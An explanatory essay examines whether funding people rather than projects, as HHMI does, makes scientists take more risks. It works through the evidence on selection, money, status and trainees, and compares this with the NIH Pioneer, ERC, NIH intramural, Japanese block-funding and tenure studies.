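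The choice of comparison group matters too. The 2009 version also compared the HHMI investigators with 92 scientists who had MERIT awards. NIH gives these awards to highly promising projects, and Ricón counts them among the NIH grants most like HHMI's. The HHMI investigators published about as many papers in the top 5% as the MERIT group and 50% more in the top 1%, a much smaller lead than they had over the prize winners. MERIT scientists may have been more accomplished to begin with, or their awards may have given them some of the same security. The raw figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

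### Hits and flops

Azoulay and colleagues also judged the scientists against their own records, in addition to the field-wide standard of the top 1%. They identified each scientist's most and least cited papers from before appointment, adjusting for the papers' age. A later paper that did better than the most cited one was a hit, and one that did worse than the least cited one was a flop. For example, if a scientist's earlier papers ranged from the 40th to the 98th percentile by citations, a later paper at the 99th percentile would be a hit and one at the 30th would be a flop.

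The HHMI investigators published more of both. They had 35% more flops than the prize winners, according to the published article's introduction. The results table in the working paper gives 31% to 37%, depending on how the researchers weighted the comparison group. The published figure falls within that range, so the discrepancy matters little.

More surprisingly, the raw averages are almost the same, at 3.48 flops per scientist in one group and 3.45 in the other. The difference appears only after the statistical adjustment. This may be because a paper usually has to do worse to count as a flop if its author has many early papers, since the worst of thirty papers tends to be worse than the worst of ten. The adjustment gives more weight to prize winners with strong records, who would then be less likely to publish a flop. For the adjusted difference to be 35%, the reweighted prize winners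 would have to average only about 2.6 flops.

The researchers stress this result because it is hard to explain if HHMI simply picks very talented people, who should presumably fail less often. They concede that the judges might instead be good at spotting scientists who are about to start new lines of research, in which case the hits and flops would have happened without HHMI's support.

But the investigators also published 39% more papers, which gave them more chances to produce a flop. Imagine a scientist who would otherwise have published 100 papers, with 10 in the top 1% and 10 flops. Applying the study's estimates gives 139 papers, with about 20 in the top 1% and 13 or 14 flops. The share of papers in the top 1% rises from 10% to 14%, while the share of flops stays just under 10%. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from different models, but it suggests that an individual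 HHMI paper was no more likely to flop than before.

The extra flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear, because the share of papers that flopped didn't rise. It should have risen if investigators had been making much riskier bets. But it didn't fall either, as it probably would have if HHMI laboratories had simply become better at everything. The results fit a moderate increase in risk, with most of the change among the best papers.

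### Four or five years without a visible difference

The HHMI group's output pulled ahead of the comparison group's only four or five years after the appointments began, which is about the length of one HHMI term at the time. Manso's theory predicts such a delay, but larger budgets could also explain it, because a laboratory that has just received more money needs time to hire people, train them and finish experiments, even if it keeps working on the same topics.

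The first HHMI review therefore came just as the gap began to open. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at that review and 28.3% at the second. At those rates, an investigator had about a 61% chance of passing both, so the appointment was much less secure than tenure. The researchers also found that the second review depended much more on performance than the first, which supports the investigators' impression that the first was lenient.

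Because HHMI tapered off its support gradually, even an investigator who failed the first review had HHMI money for around seven years, longer than the gap took to appear. Someone who failed only at the second review would have had it for about twelve years.

### Keywords, journals and trainees

After appointment, HHMI investigators moved somewhat further from their earlier work than the prize winners did. Azoulay and colleagues found that the subject headings on the investigators' old and new papers overlapped about 10% less than the prize winners' did. In the raw averages that Ricón used, the overlap was 18% lower. Both figures suggest a move into neighboring topics more than a complete change of field.

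The study gives stronger evidence that Hughes investigators took up topics new to them than that they moved into newer areas of biology. Plain difference-in-differences found no statistically significant change in the age of the headings on their papers. Other methods found one, but Ricón put the difference at about 0.027 years, or ten days, in his Nintil review.

After appointment, a more diverse set of journals cited the HHMI investigators' papers, compared with the prize winners' papers and with the investigators' own earlier work. This suggests the investigators' results became useful to people in other specialties. The change was probably small, because the two groups' raw averages on this measure were close to equal both before appointment and at the end of the study.

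The HHMI investigators also mentored more scientists who went on to win early-career prizes. MIT News reported an average of 1.13 per investigator, compared with 0.24 per scientist in the comparison group of prize winners. The researchers thought that adventurous students and postdoctoral researchers might seek out HHMI laboratories. If so, some of the bolder work may have come from the people who joined these laboratories rather than from a change in the investigators' own habits.

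### Harsher scores from NIH

HHMI investigators could also compete for NIH grants, and many did, because the appointment doesn't pay for everything a laboratory needs. Ricón gives the example of Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, who became an HHMI investigator in 2018 and still received NIH grants in 2019 and 2020. In the study, investigators relied less on NIH over time. Before appointment, they had received 35% more NIH money than the prize winners, but by the end they received 18% less.

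The scores on these applications show how reviewers rated the scientists' plans before anyone knew how they would turn out. After their appointment, HHMI investigators received worse scores from NIH reviewers than the prize winners did. The investigators were becoming more successful by most other measures, so it would be odd if their proposals had simply become worse. Perhaps they were proposing riskier work, which NIH panels marked down as they had marked down Capecchi's gene targeting.

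The scores may also have more mundane explanations. Reviewers may have felt that scientists with HHMI money needed a grant less than other applicants did. Investigators with a guaranteed salary may also have spent less time polishing their applications. The scores alone can't rule out either explanation, but the investigators' move away from their earlier topics makes it more plausible that their proposals were riskier.

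## Did the funding terms cause the difference?

The terms may have caused part of the difference, but the study can't show how much. HHMI chose these scientists carefully, gave them more money, raised their standing and probably made their laboratories more attractive to students. Any of these could have led to more highly cited papers even if the scientists took no more risks than before, and the effect of selection is the hardest to rule out.

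### What the panel could see

Before appointment, the future investigators had averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. The medians were closer, at 5 and 3, because a few investigators with extraordinary records raised their group's average. The most successful investigator had 73 such papers, while the most successful prize winner had 27, even though there were five times as many prize winners. In his Nintil review, Ricón argued that a gap this large is hard to remove by statistical adjustment. Azoulay and colleagues did drop four investigators whose records were too strong to compare with anyone else's.

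The bigger worry is what the records leave out. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed senior HHMI administrators about what the institute looked for, and based their statistical model of selection on the answers. But HHMI's panel also studied the nominees' plans and credentials in depth. Ricón doubts that anyone could identify the future investigators from a table of citations and grants without at least reading some of their papers or visiting their laboratories.

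He also points to the model's poor fit. Its pseudo-R² is 0.16, where zero would mean that it predicts no better than giving every scientist the same chance of appointment. The low value is a problem if the unexplained part of HHMI's choice reflected real promise, which it probably did, since the panel's job was to find promise. If HHMI had instead chosen at random, the model would have explained nothing and the comparison would have been ideal.

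Ricón compares this to picking fund managers. Some managers of the 100 funds with the best recent returns are skilled and others have been lucky, but their records look the same. The lucky managers' returns later fall back towards the average.

Suppose that 100 scientists have each published four top papers in five years. Half of them consistently publish at that rate, and the other half normally publish two but have just had an unusually good five years. A panel that can tell them apart appoints 20 of the consistently strong ones, who publish four each over the next five years. The other 80 average 2.75, because 30 of them publish four and 50 publish two. The appointed scientists therefore publish 45% more, although the appointment had no effect on their output. Matching on past papers can't prevent this, because all 100 had the same publication record. The same process would explain why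 the comparison group's output of top papers declined.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that the two groups' weighted output moved in parallel before the appointments. It would have done so in the invented example too, so parallel histories don't show that the funding terms caused the gap. The timing after the appointments is better evidence that they did. Scientists who had just been lucky should have fallen back quickly, but the two groups stayed level for about three years, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But a panel that could recognize a good idea years before it led to papers might have produced the same pattern.

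The researchers' second reply is that talented people shouldn't flop more often. But the flop estimate compares the two groups only after appointment, so unlike the main estimates, it can't subtract a lasting difference between them. The researchers also counted papers in the bottom quarter of the whole field by citations. Their preferred estimate was that HHMI investigators published 17% more of these, but the margin of error was wide enough to include both a large fall and a large rise.

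Their third reply is that scientists who already liked risk couldn't just sign themselves up, because universities made the nominations and had about two slots each on average. Ricón answers that a university that knew what HHMI looked for would nominate adventurous people anyway. The researchers also note that similar panels chose the prize winners. But those panels judged scientists at the start of their independent careers, when it was hard to separate their work from their mentors'. HHMI typically chose people close to a tenure decision, so it had several more years of evidence.

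The researchers asked eight current and former investigators how they had used their freedom. Some had waited until their first renewal before branching out, while others had been eager to start at once on a new disease or a new laboratory organism. HHMI may well have selected the second group for their eagerness, but they might not have been able to act on it with ordinary grants. Selection and freedom could both have mattered, and the data don't limit how much of the gap was due to selection.

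### Two points where the critique goes wrong

One of Ricón's criticisms seems to rest on a misreading. He took the estimated change in the age of investigators' subject headings, 0.027, to be in years, which would be about ten days. According to the notes to the study's results, the estimates come from a Poisson model, in which a coefficient represents a proportional change. On that reading, the headings became about 2.7% younger, or roughly seven months given their average age of about 23 years.

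The raw data support the proportional reading. Before appointment, the average age was 22.8 years for the investigators' headings and 23.4 for the prize winners', a gap of about 2.4%. The study's simplest comparison of the two groups gives a coefficient of 0.028, which is close to that gap if it means 2.8% but far too small if it means 0.028 years, or about ten days. The effect is still small, but it is more than twenty times as large as Ricón thought.

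He also misreported Azoulay and colleagues as admitting that their preferred estimate of 97% is more vulnerable to earlier trends than the plain estimate of 43%. They argue the opposite. The future investigators published unusually well just before their appointments. If that burst was temporary, plain difference-in-differences treats it as their normal level and understates their later gain. Weighting compares them with prize winners who had similarly strong records, but this overstates the gain if many of those prize winners had been lucky. The 43% is therefore not necessarily the more cautious figure. The true effect could lie between the two estimates, or below both if HHMI picked people who were about to improve anyway.

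### Money

HHMI investigators had generous budgets, and Azoulay and colleagues concede that the investigators didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. That matters to a funder choosing between one such appointment and several project grants. The researchers reply that papers per dollar is a poor measure if truly creative ideas are scarce, because extra money then can't buy many more of them. They add that the objection about budgets applies less to their findings on new topics and citing journals, which don't depend on how much a laboratory published.

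Economists measure the effect of money as an elasticity, the percentage rise in output for each 1% rise in funding. In a 2007 working paper cited by Azoulay and colleagues, Jacob and Lefgren compared NIH applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. They found that the elasticity of citations with respect to R01 money was small and often indistinguishable from zero. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying that figure to HHMI's very different scientists, but it gives a sense of scale. If an appointment tripled a laboratory's budget, an elasticity of 0.1 would raise output by about 12%. The elasticity would have to be about 0.6 for the money alone to produce 97% more top papers, and about 0.3 for it to produce even 43% more.

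Grant size also predicted impact only weakly in Canada. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) found that grant size accounted for at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers. It also cited an earlier finding that the productivity of NIH-funded scientists leveled off above $700,000 a year in funding.

HHMI's funding may also have saved investigators time on grant applications. They submitted an average of 3.2 R01 applications between 2003 and 2008, compared with 5.1 for the prize winners. The extra money and time together probably don't explain most of the increase in top papers, unless funding raises output far more in elite laboratories than it did for Jacob and Lefgren's applicants.

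### Status

Scientists might also cite HHMI investigators more because of the HHMI name, which investigators can add to their affiliation on every paper. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested this in *Matthew* using citations to papers that investigators wrote before their appointment.

They started with 424 investigators appointed between 1984 and 2003. For each paper an investigator had published before the appointment, they looked for a near twin by an early-career prize winner. The twin had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, list the prize winner in the same position as the investigator, and have an almost identical citation history up to the appointment. They found twins for 3,636 papers, about half of the total.

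In the main comparisons, papers that were two or more years old at the appointment did not receive more citations than their twins afterwards. Papers from the year before the appointment received about 24 more citations over ten years than their twins, which averaged 68. The increase was larger for novel papers, for papers in less prominent journals and for younger investigators.

Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence that status explains very little of their result. That is a bit too confident, because the effect was strongest for recent and unusual work, and every paper in the HHMI study's follow-up period was new when it appeared. But *Matthew* also compares papers written after appointment. The investigators' papers received only about 12% more citations than those of prize winners with similar records, and that difference reflects all the investigators' advantages, not just status.

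A 12% boost could still push some papers over a citation threshold. As a rough illustration, suppose that doubling the threshold cuts the number of papers above it to a quarter. Adding 12% to every paper's citations would then put about 25% more papers over the threshold, well short of 97%.

Prestige might also make editors more willing to accept a paper. When Azoulay, Stuart and Wang compared only papers from the same journals, more than a third of the 12% premium disappeared. Either the investigators wrote better papers, or they found it easier to get into good journals. Election to the National Academy of Sciences is hard to interpret for a similar reason. About a third of the HHMI group became members, compared with 4% of the prize winners, but existing members, many of them HHMI investigators, vote on new ones.

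The study may understate the difference, because scientists in the comparison group may have benefited from working with HHMI laboratories. Of the 73 investigators, 59 had written papers with at least one scientist in that group.

### Students and postdocs

An HHMI investigator typically leads 10 to 25 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians. Azoulay and colleagues think adventurous trainees may have sought out these laboratories, since trainees, unlike the investigators, could choose where to apply. The delay before the gap opened fits this explanation, because new students need time to publish important work.

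A gifted student who joins an HHMI laboratory can't also work in another. Some of the HHMI group's gain may therefore have been a loss to other laboratories, possibly including the comparison group's, which would have widened the measured gap by raising one group's results and lowering the other's. A funder that appointed thousands of investigators couldn't repeat this effect, because the number of gifted students would stay the same. The study counts the trainees who later won prizes but doesn't measure how good they were when they arrived, so the size of this effect is unknown.

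### One estimate for the whole package

After considering these alternatives, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that HHMI's incentives are the likely cause. Even if they are right, their estimate measures the combined effect of all the terms, since investigators received them together.

One funding term, the length of the initial appointment, varied among HHMI investigators. Assistant professors were appointed for three years, associate professors for five and full professors for seven. Because the length depended entirely on rank, if those with longer appointments did bolder work, the difference might be due to age or experience. The groups to compare are also small, since only about 11 of the 73 investigators had the shortest appointment and about 11 had the longest.

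The pressure to perform also increased over time. An additional paper in the top 1% raised an investigator's chance of a second renewal by about five percentage points, but made no detectable difference to the chance of a first. The gap in output opened around the end of the first term, as investigators began working towards the stricter review. Early tolerance may have begun to produce results by then, or the investigators may have been responding to the tougher standard. Under Manso's theory, the gap would come from the combination of early tolerance and a tougher standard later.

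### From 73 biologists to everyone else

Azoulay and colleagues write that their results aren't a critique of NIH and may not apply to less exceptional scientists. Some of their estimates are weak evidence for the second point. In a weighted comparison after appointment, the HHMI advantage in top papers was 126% for scientists like those HHMI appointed and 94% for the whole sample. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the scientists in the whole sample were all elite too.

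They also doubt that HHMI's feedback would stay as good in a much larger program, because giving it takes so much of eminent scientists' time. For political reasons, NIH also has to spread its money across many institutions, including less famous ones, and it may find a decision about a project easier to defend to Congress than one about a person.

*‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress* (2024) quotes the study's conclusion to support a plan to fund a broader range of scientists, although the researchers had warned that the results might not apply to a broader group. As of December 2026, no replication, reanalysis or full study of a later group of HHMI investigators is known. The comparison of later papers in *Matthew* comes closest, since it covers almost six times as many investigators, but it measures citations per paper, not the number of top papers each scientist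 produced.

### Runners-up and lotteries

A better test would compare new investigators with the scientists HHMI almost appointed. Azoulay and colleagues had no information on these runners-up. They also couldn't compare people just above and just below a fixed score, because HHMI's reviewers gave letter grades and the standard for appointment depended on the quality of the other nominees.

Studies of other programs have also compared winners with finalists. IDA, a nonprofit research institute, followed both groups for the NIH New Innovator Award, using a survey, publication records and later NIH grants. It found no significant differences between them except in how often their work appeared on journal covers. Evaluators of NIH's Pioneer Award used finalists as one of their comparison groups. Finalists may still be weaker than winners, however, if the judges have some skill at ranking them.

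Choosing among finalists at random would solve that problem. HHMI's panel could choose 60 scientists it would be happy to appoint and then draw 30 of them by lot. The two groups would then be similar, on average, in whatever the panel had noticed about them, including any promise that their publications didn't yet show.

The trial would have to be fairly large because output varies widely between scientists. In the HHMI study, the standard deviation of scientists' career totals of top papers was about as large as the average. With that much variation, a simple trial would need roughly 16 scientists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in top papers, 85 for a 43% increase and 300 for a 23% increase. Adjusting for the scientists' earlier records would reduce these numbers. The results would also take about a decade if the gap between the groups again took four or five years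 to appear.

Azoulay and Li (2022) suggest in *Scientific Grant Funding* that funders run randomized experiments on their own practices. A lottery among HHMI finalists would rule out selection as an explanation, but the winners would still have more money, more prestige and perhaps better students. To separate the effect of the terms from that of the money, the funder could give the losing finalists the same amount through ordinary project grants.

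## What have other programs that fund people shown?

Evaluations of other programs support some parts of the HHMI result and contradict others. Experts rated papers by winners of NIH's Pioneer Award above papers from ordinary NIH grants, although ordinary grants produced more papers and citations per dollar. Large European grants did not make senior scientists' research more novel. In Japan, papers from project grants were more novel on average than papers from funding that came with the job, but the opposite was true for junior scientists and women. None of these programs offered HHMI's exact terms, and the evaluators rarely measured success in the same way, so some of the results may only seem to conflict.

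### NIH's Pioneer Award

NIH started the Pioneer Award in 2004 as an experiment. Biomedical researchers had told the agency that R01 review discouraged risk by requiring detailed experimental plans and preliminary data, according to NIH's *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations*. Many also believed that past innovation predicts future innovation and that reviewers should give it more weight. NIH therefore asked applicants for a short essay instead of a detailed plan, and gave each winner up to $500,000 a year for direct research costs for five years. It did not offer renewals, so winners had to go back to other grants afterwards.

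The evaluators followed the 35 scientists who won in the first three years and compared them with finalists who had missed out, R01 holders with similar records, and HHMI investigators.

The evaluation used expert ratings as well as citations. The 94 experts rated 1,923 papers and gave those by Pioneer winners higher ratings than those from R01 grants. Like citations, expert ratings can favor well-known scientists, because specialists can often guess which laboratory a paper came from. Still, these ratings make it less likely that citation habits alone explain why scientists with this kind of funding appear so successful.

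The award looks less impressive per dollar. When the evaluators compared it with R01 grants that cost the same in total, the R01 grants yielded more papers and more citations. Both results can be true. Suppose one Pioneer Award costs as much as two R01s. The winner publishes 20 papers, 4 of them outstanding, and each R01 laboratory publishes 15, 2 of them outstanding. The winner's papers are better on average, and the winner has twice as many outstanding papers as either R01 laboratory. But the two R01 laboratories together produce 30 papers, and 4 of those are outstanding too. In this invented case, a funder that cared only about breakthroughs would have no reason to prefer either option, but a count of all papers would make the R01s look better.

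With only 35 winners, the evaluation could also have missed a large effect. If output varies as much among these scientists as it did in the HHMI study, comparing two groups of 35 would have an 80% chance of detecting a two-thirds increase in top papers, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

NIH has made few such awards. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, estimated that NIH's four programs for high-risk research receive about 0.15% of the agency's budget for outside research and fund roughly 5% of applicants. They added that NIH had recently put one of the four on hold. Programs this selective can choose exceptional people, so their results may not hold for a scheme meant to fund hundreds of laboratories, such as Canada's Foundation grants.

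NIH's R35 awards support an investigator's whole program of research, usually for at least five years. An R35 can replace the scientist's existing R01s, which are NIH's ordinary grants. The two cost about the same, so comparing R35 and R01 holders could separate the effect of the grant's terms from the effect of the amount of money better than the HHMI and Pioneer comparisons can.

### Who wins a European Research Council grant

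The European Research Council (ERC) was founded in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research, and it is large enough for a more precise test. Its grants last up to five years and pay up to €1.5 million for scientists starting their independent careers and up to €2.5 million for established ones. The ERC combines the two funding models. Applicants must propose a project, but they choose the topic and the team, and panels look closely at their records. In the first round, a panel reads a short proposal and a curriculum vitae, and a little over 20% of applicants advance. In the second, outside experts also review the full proposal, and about half of those remaining win.

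Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, asked whether the ERC chose scientists who did novel research and whether its funding made their research more novel. Their working paper, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), uses about 10,000 applications from 2007 to 2013. They count an applicant's record as novel if at least one paper from the previous five years was in the top 1% of its field for unusual combinations of cited journals. About 14% of applicants had such a paper, and about 27% had a paper in the top 1% by citations.

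Applicants with novel records were less likely to win than otherwise similar applicants. The table converts the working paper's estimates into chances of funding, using a baseline of 10% for an applicant with neither kind of paper.

| Applicant's papers from the previous five years | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No highly novel or highly cited paper | 10% |
| Highly novel paper only | 7% |
| Highly cited paper only | 20% |
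| Both | 15% |

A highly cited paper roughly doubled an applicant's chances, but a highly novel paper reduced them by about a quarter, whether or not it was also highly cited. Scientists who had taken risks and succeeded therefore did worse than those who had succeeded without taking risks.

The penalty is hard to see in the raw success rates, but it appears when Veugelers and colleagues compare applicants with similar numbers of papers. They make this comparison because people who publish more have more chances to produce an unusual paper. Their measure of novelty is also coarse, since one unusual paper was enough to count as a novel record and applicants had published 18 papers on average in the five years. The researchers couldn't read the proposals or the reviewers' comments, so they don't know whether scientists with novel records had proposed novel projects.

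Highly cited applicants with novel records were penalized mainly in the first round, when each panel had 100 to 200 applications to review and may have relied on citation counts and journal rankings. Less cited applicants with novel records were penalized mainly in the second round, when specialists read the full proposal. The ERC's governing council reminded panels of its mission to support risky work but left the decisions to them. One panel member later advised applicants, "Don't be fooled by the ERC adage 'high risk, high gain'", and told them to remember feasibility.

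Veugelers and colleagues also found a larger penalty for early-career applicants than for senior ones, but chance could easily explain the difference. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, early-career applicants at top institutions escaped the penalty, perhaps because panels trusted a familiar name. The same review describes similar results for two other programs meant to support new kinds of research. Scientists with a taste for novelty were more likely than others to apply to Switzerland's SINERGIA program but less likely to win. They were also more likely to apply to a French program but had no better chance of winning.

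Judging people instead of plans doesn't necessarily lead to bolder research, because a panel can still avoid risk by choosing the applicant with the most conventional successes. HHMI's panels may have done something similar, since the scientists they chose had already stood out for their top papers but not for exploration.

### Whether ERC money changed the research

To find the grants' effect, Veugelers and colleagues compared the five years before each application with the five years after. Senior winners did not become more likely than unsuccessful applicants to publish a highly novel paper. Early-career winners did, but only compared with applicants rejected in the second round. Part of that gap opened because those rejected applicants published less novel work afterward.

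Suppose, for example, that 15% of both winning and losing early-career finalists have a highly novel paper before they apply. Afterwards, the share rises to 16% among the winners and falls to 12% among the losers. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 4 percentage points, but 3 of those points come from the decline among the losers. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share has fallen from 15% to 14%.

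Such a result could mean that all the finalists would have become more cautious as their careers advanced, and that the grant prevented this in the winners. Or it could mean that rejection itself made the losers more cautious. Veugelers and colleagues tentatively favor the second explanation, that the losers concluded funders don't reward risk and prepared safer applications. In that case, the competition may have discouraged about as much novelty as the grants encouraged. The HHMI study is less exposed to this problem because Azoulay and colleagues chose comparison scientists because they had won prizes, not because HHMI had just rejected them.

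The researchers also removed 340 failed applications from scientists who won an ERC grant within the next five years. This was reasonable because ERC money paid for some of those scientists' later work. But it limited the comparison group to people who didn't win a grant in that period, and they may have been more discouraged than the typical unsuccessful applicant.

One possible reason the grant had no effect on senior winners is that it added little protection, since they already had secure jobs and other sources of money. Another is that their habits were already fixed. Franzoni and Veugelers cite work by Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström, who found that doctoral students pick up their supervisors' attitude to risk and keep it for at least ten years, even when they change topics and employers.

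Five years may also be too short to detect an effect. HHMI investigators pulled ahead of the prize winners only four or five years after appointment, and the ERC data stop at five years, or four for the 2013 applicants. Citations show no clearer sign of a benefit. In the raw figures, the share of scientists with a top-1% paper fell after the application among both winners and losers. People tend to apply for a big grant when their recent record is unusually good, so some decline was likely with or without a grant.

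That share is also a poor guide to a program for elite scientists, because it only counts whether a scientist has at least one top paper and doesn't change if someone goes from three to six. Most HHMI investigators already had several such papers before their appointments, so this measure would have missed most of their later gain.

### Salaried scientists at NIH

NIH also employs scientists in its own laboratories, as the private Arc Institute now does in California. In fiscal year 2022, NIH spent about $5 billion on this research, compared with $39 billion on grants to outside institutions. Senior investigators in these laboratories don't apply for grants. Outside scientists review their work, usually every four years, and judge what they have done rather than what they plan to do. In this respect, their terms are closer to HHMI's than the ERC's are.

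A comparison of 1,594 NIH intramural projects with about 97,000 outside grants from 2009 to 2019 found that, per dollar, the outside grants yielded more papers and citations, but the intramural projects yielded more work that later clinical articles cited. Clinical citations are closer to NIH's purpose of improving health. The pattern held when the comparison included only outside grants that matched the intramural projects in topic and in the scientists' earlier publications and collaborations.

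The longer projects by NIH's own scientists were less focused on humans than the longer outside grants, so a greater focus on patients doesn't seem to explain the intramural program's clinical advantage. NIH may hire people whose interests suit its mission, in which case the advantage is a selection effect and has little to do with freedom from grant applications.

The figures per dollar also favor outside grants partly because universities pay some of the cost of the work that NIH supports on their campuses, including some student labor, while NIH pays nearly the full cost of its own laboratories. The data also exclude about 70,000 projects with renewals. Renewed grants are often the ones that went well, so the comparison leaves out some of the best long-running projects.

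Neither result tests the main HHMI finding, because average citations per dollar don't show whether intramural scientists produced more exceptional papers or more flops. A laboratory with one highly cited paper and nine that were rarely cited could have the same average as one with ten moderately cited papers.

### Block funding in Japan

Many Japanese professors have both block funding from their universities, which comes with the position, and project grants, which they compete for. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh surveyed scientists about a large sample of projects and measured the novelty of the resulting papers by how rarely other papers combined the same sources.

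The researchers tested the common criticism that competitive grants lead to conventional work. On average, papers from competitive grants were more novel than papers from block funding. But this held only for high-status researchers, such as senior scientists and men. Among lower-status researchers, especially junior scientists and women, papers from block funding were more novel.

Franzoni and Veugelers cite the study as evidence that creative, interdisciplinary work was more common under block funding. That is true of the lower-status researchers but not of the sample as a whole.

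Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the split. Reviewers may accept an odd idea from an eminent professor that they would reject from an unknown one. Eminent scientists can also attract several grants and move effort between them, as Capecchi did, while a scientist with a single grant has to do the work they proposed.

Sorting could produce the same pattern even if the type of funding didn't change anyone's behavior. A senior professor with an exciting new idea might seek a grant for it and use block funding for routine work. A junior colleague who expects reviewers to dislike unusual ideas might do the reverse. The study compares projects at one point in time, so it can't separate sorting from an effect of the funding. The penalty for novel records at the ERC suggests the junior colleague's caution would be reasonable.

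Block funding also differs from an HHMI appointment in that universities give it to professors in general, not to a few people whom a panel has picked as exceptional. The Japanese study is therefore better evidence about the value of secure money than about the value of choosing the right person.

### The programs side by side

| Program | Terms | Comparison group | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
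| HHMI investigators | About five years in the 1990s, renewable | Early-career prize winners with NIH grants | More top papers and more flops | HHMI may have picked people who were about to do better anyway |
| NIH Pioneer Award | Five years, up to $500,000 a year | Finalists, R01 holders, HHMI investigators | Higher expert ratings than R01 papers, but fewer papers and citations for the same money | Only 35 winners |
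| ERC grants | Up to five years, up to €2.5 million, for a proposed project | Rejected applicants | More novelty only among early-career winners, partly because losers became more cautious | Rejection may have changed the comparison group |
| NIH intramural research | Salary and laboratory, with a review about every four years | Outside NIH grants | Fewer papers and citations per dollar, more clinical influence | Universities subsidize the outside grants |
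| Japanese block funding | Comes with a university post | Competitive project grants | Less novel on average, more novel for junior scientists and women | Scientists may choose which ideas to pay for with which money |

### Agreement and disagreement with the HHMI study

The programs' results are most consistent on cost. Pioneer winners and NIH's salaried scientists produced fewer papers for the money than scientists with ordinary grants, and HHMI investigators produced no more. A funder that wants as many papers as possible should probably keep awarding project grants. The case for funding people depends on the value of a few exceptional papers, and only the HHMI study measured those in detail.

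The HHMI and ERC studies measured novelty differently, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators moved away from their own earlier topics. Veugelers and colleagues checked whether ERC winners' papers cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. An immunologist who takes up neuroscience makes a large move by the first measure, but may write an ordinary neuroscience paper by the second. Both HHMI investigators and senior ERC winners could therefore have changed direction without writing papers that were novel by the ERC study's measure.

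Career stage may explain some of the remaining difference. In both Europe and Japan, secure or generous funding was linked to more novel work among junior scientists but not among senior ones. Although HHMI investigators were elite, most of those appointed in the 1990s were not yet full professors. They were probably closer in age to the winners of the ERC's mid-career grants, who average 40, than to the winners of its senior grants, who average 52. If security matters most before a scientist is established, all three results could be correct.

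The grants also differed in what happened when they ended. An HHMI investigator could expect a lenient first review and, if that went badly, two more years of funding. An ERC winner had to compete again after five years, in front of panels that seemed to prefer conventional records. Manso's theory predicts little exploration when scientists don't expect the funder to reward it later, so the weak ERC results are compatible with his explanation of HHMI's success. But the results are also compatible with long grants having no effect on risk-taking and HHMI having chosen better people.

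## Which terms of a grant change the risks scientists take?

Lengthening a grant seems to change very little by itself. Job security and renewal rules probably matter more. American professors publish more unusual work after they get tenure, and NIH is less likely to renew grants whose holders took risks. But tenure and renewal weren't assigned at random, so other differences between scientists might explain some of these findings.

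### Length and size

Long grants are usually also large. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) examined about 222,000 grants to large American research institutions and found that each extra year came with about $500,000 more on average. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants ran for more than six years and paid less than $1 million. A funder therefore can't learn much about the effect of length by comparing existing long and short grants.

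Myers and Tham instead asked professors about a hypothetical grant. They emailed about 132,000 people and got usable answers from 4,175. Each professor was offered $100,000 to $2 million over two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random, and could spend the money on any research. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make. They could choose riskier projects, faster work, projects less related to their current work, larger versions of ongoing projects, or more accurate and reliable work.

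Just over half of the scientists chose riskier projects. Myers and Tham estimate that doubling the length of the grant would raise that share by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Length had its clearest effect on speed, as doubling it cut the share who wanted to work faster by about four percentage points.

Doubling a grant's length raised tenured professors' interest in riskier projects by about seven points relative to that of professors without tenure. Myers and Tham suggest that a longer grant encourages risk only in people whose jobs are already secure. It doesn't change when an untenured professor comes up for tenure.

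Even among tenured professors, the effect of a longer grant is small. HHMI said it moved from five-year to seven-year terms partly to let scientists take more risk. By a rough calculation from the survey's figures, adding two years to a grant would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about two percentage points.

Larger grants made professors slightly more likely to expand ongoing projects and slightly less likely to start unrelated ones. Myers and Tham think the reason may be that new directions need scarce specialists, such as a postdoctoral researcher with a particular skill. A laboratory can try a new idea cheaply but may struggle to expand it. If so, HHMI's large budgets probably don't explain why its investigators move into new topics.

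The professors also valued money far above time. Myers and Tham showed each of them a short grant of a stated size and asked how much a longer one would have to pay to be equally attractive. The short grants averaged $782,000 over three and a half years. For grants that averaged eight years, the professors would have accepted $607,000. Myers and Tham modeled the value of a grant of A dollars over D years as proportional to

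A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

and estimated γ at about 0.77. Making a grant 1% larger is then worth about as much as making it 3.3% longer. A professor with these preferences would be indifferent between $1 million over five years and about $810,000 over ten. One likely reason is that few professors depend on a single grant. The average respondent had about $431,000 guaranteed over the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000.

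All of these answers are about hypothetical grants, so they can't show what professors would do with real ones. Random assignment does keep professors who just like to call themselves bold from biasing the comparison between long and short grants, because they were equally likely to see either.

The hypothetical grant also differed from an HHMI appointment. A longer version gave the professor more time to spend the same sum, with no prospect of renewal and no phase-out funding at the end. The survey is therefore good evidence that giving scientists longer to spend a fixed sum would have little effect, but weaker evidence about seven years of full support.

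### Tenure

Tenure gives professors far more security than any grant does. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure in the United States between 2012 and 2015. It compares each professor's papers from the five years before tenure with those from the five years after.

After tenure, a larger share of the professors' papers combined earlier work in unusual ways. About two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic, and nearly all kept at least one old topic. But their papers became less likely to reach the top 5% by citations, and the number of top-5% papers they published per year generally fell.

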